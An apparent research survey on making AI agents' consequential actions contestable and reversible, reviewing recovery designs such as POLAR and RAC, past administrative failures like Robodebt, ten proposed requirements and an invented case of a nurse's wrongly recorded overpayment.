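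*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions a scheme with a further class for idempotent actions, which are safe to repeat. An action that is safe to repeat cannot always be undone, however. For example, an email service may ignore a second copy of a message but cannot recall the first.

POLAR turns the classes into a score before an agent acts. A person who knows the tools lists their reversals and assigns each a confidence between 0 and 1. A partly compensable action also has a loss between 0 and 1, and an irreversible action always scores 0. Suppose the confidence that an agent can cancel a booking is 0.95 and the fee counts as a loss of 0.2. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80, so the agent cannot make this booking. For a plan with several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score.

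Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. In airline tasks, the average results of four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, five of the six did worse. Overall, POLAR helped in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. It may not have helped more often because customers often want something irreversible, and a system that refuses it doesn't provide the service they asked for. The score also measures only whether an action can be reversed, and a fully reversible action may still be wrong.

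A fixed label can become outdated as well. POLAR can account for some changes because it checks certain conditions against current data before approving an action, but its checks don't cover who will later rely on the result. The agency can erase a debt entry completely in the first minute, but erasing it after the employer has made a deduction and the collector has reported a default leaves most of the damage in place.

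### Whether easy undo makes people careless

Bhatia and Neuman suspect that reliable recovery will encourage developers to let agents guess more often. Developers already have a reason to have agents ask fewer questions, since people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading them. If a wrong hotel booking costs nothing to cancel, a developer might let the agent book when it is only 80 percent sure what the user wants. The same setting could also apply to emails and non-refundable payments, leaving the user to bear the loss from a wrong guess while the developer benefits from a smoother product.

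Bhatia and Neuman compare this with the theory that drivers take more risks when cars have seat belts. That effect is disputed even for cars, and nobody has measured it for agents, as they acknowledge. GoEX gives some reason to take the idea seriously, because its purpose was to let people check less before an agent acts. But separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions, like those in Atomix, would remove much of the danger without making recovery worse. Bhatia and Neuman also want every rollback to count against the agent that caused it, just as airlines record near misses.

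### When someone objects months later

Suppose the benefits agency in the invented case uses an AI agent to record the debt, order the wage deductions and send the rest of the debt to a collector. Every tool reports success, so RAC has no failure to respond to, and STRATUS would detect no fault in the computers. Atomix has released the letters and treated the other actions as final. GoEX could still offer an undo button, but an official who sees nothing wrong would have no reason to use it.

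When the caseworker finds the mistake in June, the logs would show which wage figures the agent used, when it ordered the deductions and which collector received the debt. SagaLLM would also have stored the model's stated reasons, although these may not be what produced the decision. If the tools' makers had labelled the command that reverses each action, the caseworker might be able to withdraw the deduction order with one command.

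Even so, the agency could not simply run the recovery system eight months late. RAC compensates every step of a task, so if the agent had processed 300 claims in one run, a rollback would also cancel the correct debts. The log, if it still exists, ends with the agency's message to the collector. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* points out that the recovery record stays inside the software that wrote it in most of these designs.

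The agent's memory may contain another copy of the error. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Such an agent might summarise the case as "claimant concealed wages" and use that summary when the claimant next applies for a benefit. Deleting the debt from the agency's database would not change the summary. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, and that an old summary can outweigh newer evidence.

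Their collection of 435 works was not meant to be exhaustive, but the research in it paid much more attention to how agents store and retrieve information than to how to retract it. They call rollback the rarest capability. Rolling back an agent's memory also would not reverse the actions the agent had already taken using it.

The designs also serve much the same people. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control system that can pause an agent, ask a person to decide or roll back a completed action. The system would keep detailed evidence of each decision for auditors, regulators and staff who investigate incidents, but the paper does not list the person affected by the decision among the users of that evidence.

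Bhatia and Neuman come closer by proposing a plain-language summary of what the system has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse. The woman with the false debt could use such a summary, but they intend it for the agent's user, which in her case is the agency.

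## Requirements for agent actions that can be contested and repaired

No correction in the earlier cases succeeded on all four of the opening questions.

| Case | Could anyone find the wrong decisions? | Could anyone stop their effects? | Did the correction reach every recipient? | Who carried the burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mostly, after staff opened the files by hand | Only debt by debt, over months | Nearly, because one agency held the debts | The agency for refunds, claimants for other losses |
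| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly, because parents had to apply | Yes, for debts to public bodies | No, credit registrations stayed | The state for most debts, parents for proving larger losses |
| Phoenix | Partly, with a backlog of several years | Often not, and deductions could begin during a dispute | Sometimes too late for the fairer tax rule | Employees, who had to check the claims |
| Ibrahim | Only after eight years in court | The no-fly listing within a day, the visa loss never | American databases only | Ibrahim and her lawyers |
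| US credit reports | Usually only if the consumer disputes an entry | Only for identity theft | Lenders only if the consumer asks | The consumer |
| European data protection law | Usually only if the person asks | Yes on request, with exceptions | Yes in principle, but refusals can stand | The person proves the error, the organisation notifies others |
| Recovery systems for AI agents | Failed steps, but rarely wrong decisions | Some hold back irreversible steps | Only within the system's own log | The affected person, who cannot see the log |

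Robodebt's refunds depended on a single agency, but an AI agent's tools usually belong to many organisations. The requirements therefore have to apply to the organisations that receive the agent's requests as well as the one that uses the agent.

### What contestability has to include

Researchers disagree about how much contestability covers. Huang and Grote limit it to giving people information. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of AI in public services, Marco Almada defined it in 2019 as the possibility of human intervention. He wanted people to be able to intervene during development as well as after a decision, and called this "contestability by design". In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues went further and proposed systems that respond to human intervention throughout their working life, with a set procedure linking the people affected to the people in control.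 *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody has validated their framework and that it gives practitioners little guidance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in American law.

Repair needs one of the broader definitions, because information alone does not stop a wage deduction. Little published work on agents covers recovery or contestability. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents. They found that 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described its logs, but only 2 clearly described recovery and only 1 clearly described contestability. The one that described contestability was the framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which is not about agents. A single researcher coded the documents, and companies may have unpublished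 safeguards.

Shi and DiFranzo also propose following a single action through permission, execution, logging, a checkpoint, validation, recovery and challenge. A company may have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages, so a general claim of "human oversight" is weak evidence that a person checked a particular message.

### Ten requirements

The deploying organisation is the one that uses the agent, such as a benefits agency or an employer. The developer builds the agent or the software around it.

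| Requirement | Who must act | How to test it | What already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record for each action | Developer builds it, deploying organisation keeps it | Reconstruct 50 random actions from the record alone | Logging software, and Colorado's record-keeping rule from 2027 |
| Record of every recipient | Deploying organisation and everyone who passes the entry on | Send out a marked dummy entry and compare where it turns up with the list | A European right to recipients' names, but no express duty to log them |
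| Freeze by type of decision | Deploying organisation and recipients | Freeze one type in a drill, then count payments wrongly taken or wrongly stopped | A European right to restrict disputed data, one person at a time |
| Notice and effective review | Deploying organisation | Mix known errors into the reviewers' cases and count how many they overturn | European rights over fully automated decisions, Colorado's review right from 2027 |
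| Correction messages that recipients acknowledge | Sender and recipients | Correct a dummy entry while one recipient is offline | Aire's repair messages, and a European duty to notify but not to reply |
| Reopening of derived decisions | Recipients, under a duty set by legislators | Rerun old decisions with the corrected entry and check what happened to those that change | German social security law, but no general duty on lenders |
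| Tested compensating action, or prior approval | Developer, tool's maker and deploying organisation | Reverse an action after somebody else has changed the same data | Partial solutions such as RAC and Atomix |
| Protection against reinsertion | Recipients and their data suppliers | Submit the deleted entry again under another company's name | A duty on American credit bureaus |
| Proof of completion | Deploying organisation, with checks by a regulator | Ask recipients directly about corrections reported as complete | Court orders such as Ibrahim's |
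| Named party that pays | Deploying organisation, under a contract or statute | File a sample claim and see whether it succeeds without a lawsuit | Liability law, insurance and experimental bonds |

Meeting all ten requirements for every action would be expensive and pointless. An agent that looks up a train time needs to meet almost none of them. They are meant for consequential decisions, where the cost of keeping records has to be weighed against the cost of clean-ups like Robodebt's.

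### Recording actions and recipients

Robodebt's staff had to open files one by one because the computer system had no marker for averaged debts. A provenance record should therefore include the rule and its version, so that a search can find every decision the rule produced. An agent's record also needs the chain of people and programs that authorised the action. In Tallam's example, a person instructs a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation software typically keeps only the most recent caller. Ding and colleagues add that an agent's outside actions should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. If someone corrects a summary in the agent's memory, the organisation can then look up what the agent did because of the false summary.

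The benefits agency in the invented case knew only its direct recipients, so each recipient has to record whom it told. The agency does not need to see those names, as long as recipients can pass a correction along the same route.

These records create a privacy risk because a full list of recipients could reveal where someone banks, rents and applies for work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can also expose workers to surveillance, and they recommend showing different people different views of one record, linked by an action number. An auditor would see permissions and policy versions, while the affected person would see only the action that concerns them, the reason given for it, the organisation responsible and how to have it corrected.

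They also want organisations to limit how long they keep evidence, but to keep it longer once a dispute begins. A short limit protects privacy but can make it impossible to repair old errors such as Australia's apportioned debts. A reasonable compromise would be to delete payslips and messages relatively early but keep the action number, rule version, amount and recipients for as long as anyone can enforce the decision.

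### Freezing, notifying and reviewing

Services Australia could not freeze only the debts calculated from averaged income because its software did not assign repayments to particular debts. Every deduction therefore needs to include the number of the decision behind it, and any system that receives a freeze with that number has to stop acting on the decision.

A person who owes money could file a false dispute to delay payment. A review deadline limits the delay, and Manthorpe's argument for pausing doubtful debts also applies here. Mass disputes, including those written by AI tools, are harder to handle. An organisation can group disputes that raise the same point and decide them together. But it should not reject a repeated dispute until it has checked its own earlier answer, which Equifax had no effective way to do.

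Ibrahim learned that she had lost her visa when she tried to board a flight. Where possible, an agent should notify the person affected before its action takes effect. The notice should contain the action number, the data used, the next step and a way to object. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends standard appeal templates because many people lack the legal and technical help they need to object. It also recommends collective challenges. A successful Robodebt appeal helped only one person, so an upheld objection should trigger a search for other decisions made under the same rule.

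The reviewer needs to know what would justify a different outcome. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* identifies three grounds:

- The system used wrong data about the person.
- It ignored evidence that outweighs the data it used.
- Other models that are equally well supported reach a different result for this person.

To illustrate the last ground, suppose a lender could have chosen any of three models that predicted past repayments equally well. If two would approve an applicant and the one in use refuses her, the refusal depends on an arbitrary choice of model. She cannot discover this herself, so the lender has to compare the models.

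The reviewer's authority matters as much as the evidence. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the company providing the AI should not decide whether a reviewer may hear a case, and that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record and a clear process for turning their decisions into remedies.

### Getting recipients to act

Ibrahim's entry stayed in the main database for seven months after a government official requested its removal. A recipient should therefore report what it changed, since confirming that a request arrived does little to show that the recipient acted on it. If no answer comes, the sender has to send the request again. Zhu and colleagues point out that the sender's log cannot prevent a second refund if the recipient keeps no record of the first request.

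Most tools give agents little help with checking or reversing their earlier actions. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) surveyed 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Toolmakers can use four standard labels to mark whether a tool only reads data, may destroy data, is safe to call twice or interacts with the outside world. No label covers how to check the outcome of an earlier call or which action reverses it.

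About 74 percent of the tools had at least one label, but a single publisher supplied 45 percent of all the tools and labelled every one of its own. Among other publishers' tools, the share was 53 percent. Trofimov and Novikov read the labels but did not call the tools, so some tools may have better safeguards than their labels suggest.

A correction message does not by itself reopen a refused loan. Legislators could require recipients to rerun a decision when they learn that an important entry was wrong, and to send any changed result to a reviewer.

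Recipients will object that decisions have to become final at some point, and that other people may have relied on them. Ohio's rule protecting people who buy land at court-ordered sales suggests a workable distinction. A recipient should reopen a decision if it can change the outcome without taking something from a third person who acted in good faith. Otherwise, the affected person should receive money. Any time limit should run from the day the recipient learns of the correction, because a limit that runs from the original decision could expire before a hidden error is found.

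Some reactions cannot be undone by any message. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier has done. The only protection is to delay the offer until the sender is sure of it.

### Testing the undo, or asking first

Developers need a stricter rule than RAC's, which does not cover tools with no known reversal. An agent should act on its own only if someone has tested a way to undo the action.

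Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is undoing the action already has permission to write that state back.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Of 536 tools rated on a five-level scale, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those were rated at the most severe level, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were stricter. A toolmaker's own label is therefore a weak basis for letting an agent act without approval.

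A test also has to allow for changes other people make in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, then tried to undo the software's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later work. Merging the versions preserved it when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, an employer that restored March's payroll file in May could erase a pay rise from April.

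Recovery can also cause new harm. If an agent issues a refund without knowing whether the original payment went through, it may return money that nobody paid. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) measures the additional external effects of such recovery attempts in recorded agent runs. An agent should therefore check what happened before it takes a compensating action.

If no compensating action exists for a step, a person should approve that step in advance. Kang and colleagues explain that in POLAR, the approver can inspect the planned recovery steps before deciding. Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing the exact change and the people it affects, because a question such as "shall I proceed?" may leave out too much.

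Requiring approval for an agent's actions can interrupt people often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 ordinary tasks that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had carried out. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per task. A cruder rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes data would have triggered 1,895. Finer categories did not reduce the interruptions, so organisations will probably have to choose which tasks to give an agent rather than rely on better labels to limit approval requests.

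### Keeping errors out and proving the repair

Equifax's block on deleted debts could fail once a collector sold the debt. If every sale had to include the original action number, the bureau could recognise the debt. The agent's own memory needs a similar block.

Ibrahim could not tell from her redress letter what the agency had corrected, if anything. A proper statement of completion lists each recipient or group of recipients, what each has changed and what remains open. The organisation that made the mistake has an interest in reporting success, so the evidence should come from the recipients where possible. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) apply this principle to failed agent actions. A receipt signed by the company that holds the data can lead to automatic payment, while one signed only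 by the agent's side goes to arbitration.

Outside certification is not always reliable either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how TrustARC certified websites' privacy practices but often carried out no checks. One study found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than others. A regulator that questions a random sample of recipients would be harder to satisfy with paperwork.

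### Paying for what remains

Michigan fought for years against paying anything beyond refunds. An organisation should therefore name the party that will pay before its agent acts.

Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' method, the agent's operator deposits a bond in advance. A contract specifies the permitted action, the recovery method, the losses covered and the formula for payment. If an agent deletes too many database records, the operator first restores them from a backup, and the bond then pays for the records still missing and the downtime. In simulated database failures, the method cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local recovery alone.

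Software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, holds the bond. In the tests, a conventional escrow account, in which one company holds the money, covered the same losses. The blockchain only adds protection if the company holding the money might refuse to pay or block disputes, so it is probably unnecessary where a court or regulator can enforce payment.

Because claims here can also be false, the design lets anyone challenge one by putting down a deposit, which the challenger loses if the claim proves valid. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each deposit 100 dollars, a successful challenger wins the claimant's deposit, and checking the claim costs the challenger 10 dollars. If *p* is the chance that the claim is false, the challenger can expect to gain 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 10 dollars, so a challenge is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 55 percent. Cutting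 the challenger's deposit to 50 dollars lowers the threshold to 40 percent, which catches more false claims but makes it cheaper to harass honest claimants.

Deposits may work between companies, but someone who has just lost part of their wages may not have 100 dollars for a deposit. The scheme also excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation because nobody can set a credible limit on the harm in advance, and the same is true of many of the worst harms from consequential decisions. It would be fairer to individuals if the deploying organisation paid first and then recovered the money from the developer or a careless recipient.

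### Identifying agents across organisations

A recipient cannot send a correction or a claim to an agent it cannot identify. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems outside the agents. They compare it to traffic lights, which make roads safer in ways that driver training cannot. They propose tying each agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, and giving each running copy its own identifier. If an agent divides a task among helpers, the identifier would link their actions to the original agent.

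Identification can endanger whistleblowers and others with good reason to remain anonymous. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold a person's identity and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action. The identifiers could also help attackers single out valuable agents.

They also propose shared rollback systems, modelled on the way banks reverse fraudulent payments. Online shops may resist because they could not predict how many orders would be reversed. Governments might have to require participation, as American law already does for disputed credit card charges. Easy rollbacks could make users careless, but insurance that leaves them part of the cost could help prevent this.

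Identifiers are useful only if other organisations recognise them, but a rollback system helps even if only one company adopts it. An employer could therefore start by adding rollback to its own payroll system.

Work on agent identity has moved faster than work on repair. Bhatia and Neuman report that Mastercard and Google released an open standard in early 2026 that ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, and the US standards institute NIST have also started work on agent identity. These projects help establish who authorised an action, but they do not settle how to undo it. Bhatia and Neuman found that none of the dominant formats for digital permits includes a remedy.

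### A worked example: the nurse's overpayment

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent to check past wages. Nadia, a nurse, ran a ward for six weeks last autumn and earned an extra 400 dollars in each of three fortnights. Her manager approved the extra pay in an email that the agent cannot search. On 3 March, the agent concludes that the hospital overpaid her by 1,200 dollars. It orders the payroll provider to deduct 200 dollars from each fortnightly wage and sends the tax agency an income statement for last year that is 1,200 dollars too low. Nadia receives a notice the same day, but she cannot find the approval and does not object.

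After two deductions she leaves for another job, and the agent asks permission to pass the remaining 800-dollar debt to a collector. A payroll officer, who has seen the same incomplete data as the agent, agrees. The tax agency, which taxes her at 20 percent, refunds 240 dollars because her income now appears lower. The collector reports a default to a credit bureau. A letting company then rejects her application for a flat, and a card company cuts her credit limit.

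Assume that everyone except the card company follows the ten requirements, although no current law would oblige them all to. The hospital has stored this record:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Action number | P-1041 |
| Decision | Nadia owes 1,200 dollars, previous balance zero |
| Type and rule | Overpayment for temporary duties, rule version 12 |
| Data used | Wages for three fortnights, job grade in her personnel file |
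| Authority | Head of payroll, who authorised the payroll agent |
| Recipients | Payroll provider and tax agency (3 March), collector (2 April) |
| Compensating actions | Cancel deductions and repay, restore the income statement, withdraw the debt |
| Last test of these actions | 12 January, on a dummy employee |
| Prior approval | Payroll officer, for the transfer to the collector |
| Reviewer | Deputy head of payroll, who can cancel the debt |
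| Who pays for other losses | The hospital |

The collector's record lists the credit bureau, and the bureau's record lists the letting company and the card company. The hospital does not see the names of those two companies.

On 27 April Nadia finds the email and disputes the debt, quoting the action number. The repair messages then go out in this order:

| Step | Sender and recipient | Message | Required answer |
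|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital to payroll provider, tax agency and collector | Freeze P-1041 | Confirmation that action has stopped |
| 2 | Collector to credit bureau | Freeze P-1041 | Confirmation that lenders cannot see the default |
| 3 | Hospital to payroll provider, after the review | Cancel the deductions and repay 400 dollars | Payment number |
| 4 | Hospital to tax agency | Restore the original income statement | New assessment |
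| 5 | Hospital to collector | Withdraw the debt | Confirmation that the file is closed |
| 6 | Collector to credit bureau | Delete the default and block P-1041 | Confirmation of both |
| 7 | Credit bureau to letting company and card company | Use the corrected report and reconsider | New outcome |
| 8 | Hospital to Nadia | Statement of completion | None |

Step 3 comes before step 4 because restoring Nadia's income means that she has to return the 240-dollar tax refund. She should have her 400 dollars back before the tax agency asks her to return the refund.

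| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent records the debt and notifies Nadia |
| 12 and 26 March | The payroll provider deducts 200 dollars each time |
| 2 April | The collector receives the debt |
| 10 April | The tax agency refunds 240 dollars |
| 20 April | The collector reports a default |
| 24 April | The letting company rejects Nadia, and the card company cuts her limit |
| 27 April, 10:00 | Nadia disputes the debt |
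| 27 April, 13:15 | The last of the three direct recipients confirms the freeze |
| 28 April, 09:30 | The credit bureau confirms the freeze |
| 29 April, 10:00 | The reviewer cancels the debt |
| 30 April | Nadia receives 400 dollars |
| 4 May | The tax agency restores her income, and the bureau deletes the default |
| 6 May | The letting company would now accept her, but has let the flat to somebody else |
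| 13 May | The deadline for answers passes without a reply from the card company |
| 20 May | The collector's monthly file still contains the default, and the bureau blocks it |

When the reviewer cancels Nadia's debt, the hospital also searches for other decisions made under rule version 12. It finds 46, freezes them and discovers that 9 are wrong, although none of the 9 employees affected had complained.

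| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time from wrong decision to dispute | 55 days |
| Time from dispute to last confirmed freeze | 23.5 hours |
| Time from dispute to review decision | 48 hours |
| Deducted wages returned | 400 of 400 dollars, three days after the dispute |
| Recipients that confirmed the correction by the deadline | 5 of 6, or 83 percent |
| Derived decisions reopened | 4 of 5, or 80 percent |
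| Similar decisions found to be wrong | 9 of 46 |

Most of the damage happened in the 55 days before the dispute. A notice identifying the document to look for would have helped Nadia more than faster messages, as would a payroll officer who asked her manager before approving the transfer to the collector.

Recipients also differ in ways the percentages don't show. The letting company counts as a success because it answered and reconsidered, even though it could not evict the new tenant. Nadia rents a similar flat for 60 dollars more a month, and the hospital pays her the difference for a year, a total of 720 dollars.

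The card company has no agreement with the hospital and does not reply. The bureau reports one correction as unanswered, and the hospital lists it as open in its statement to Nadia. The bureau gives her the company's name, and the hospital gives her a signed confirmation that the debt never existed, which she can send to the company or its regulator.
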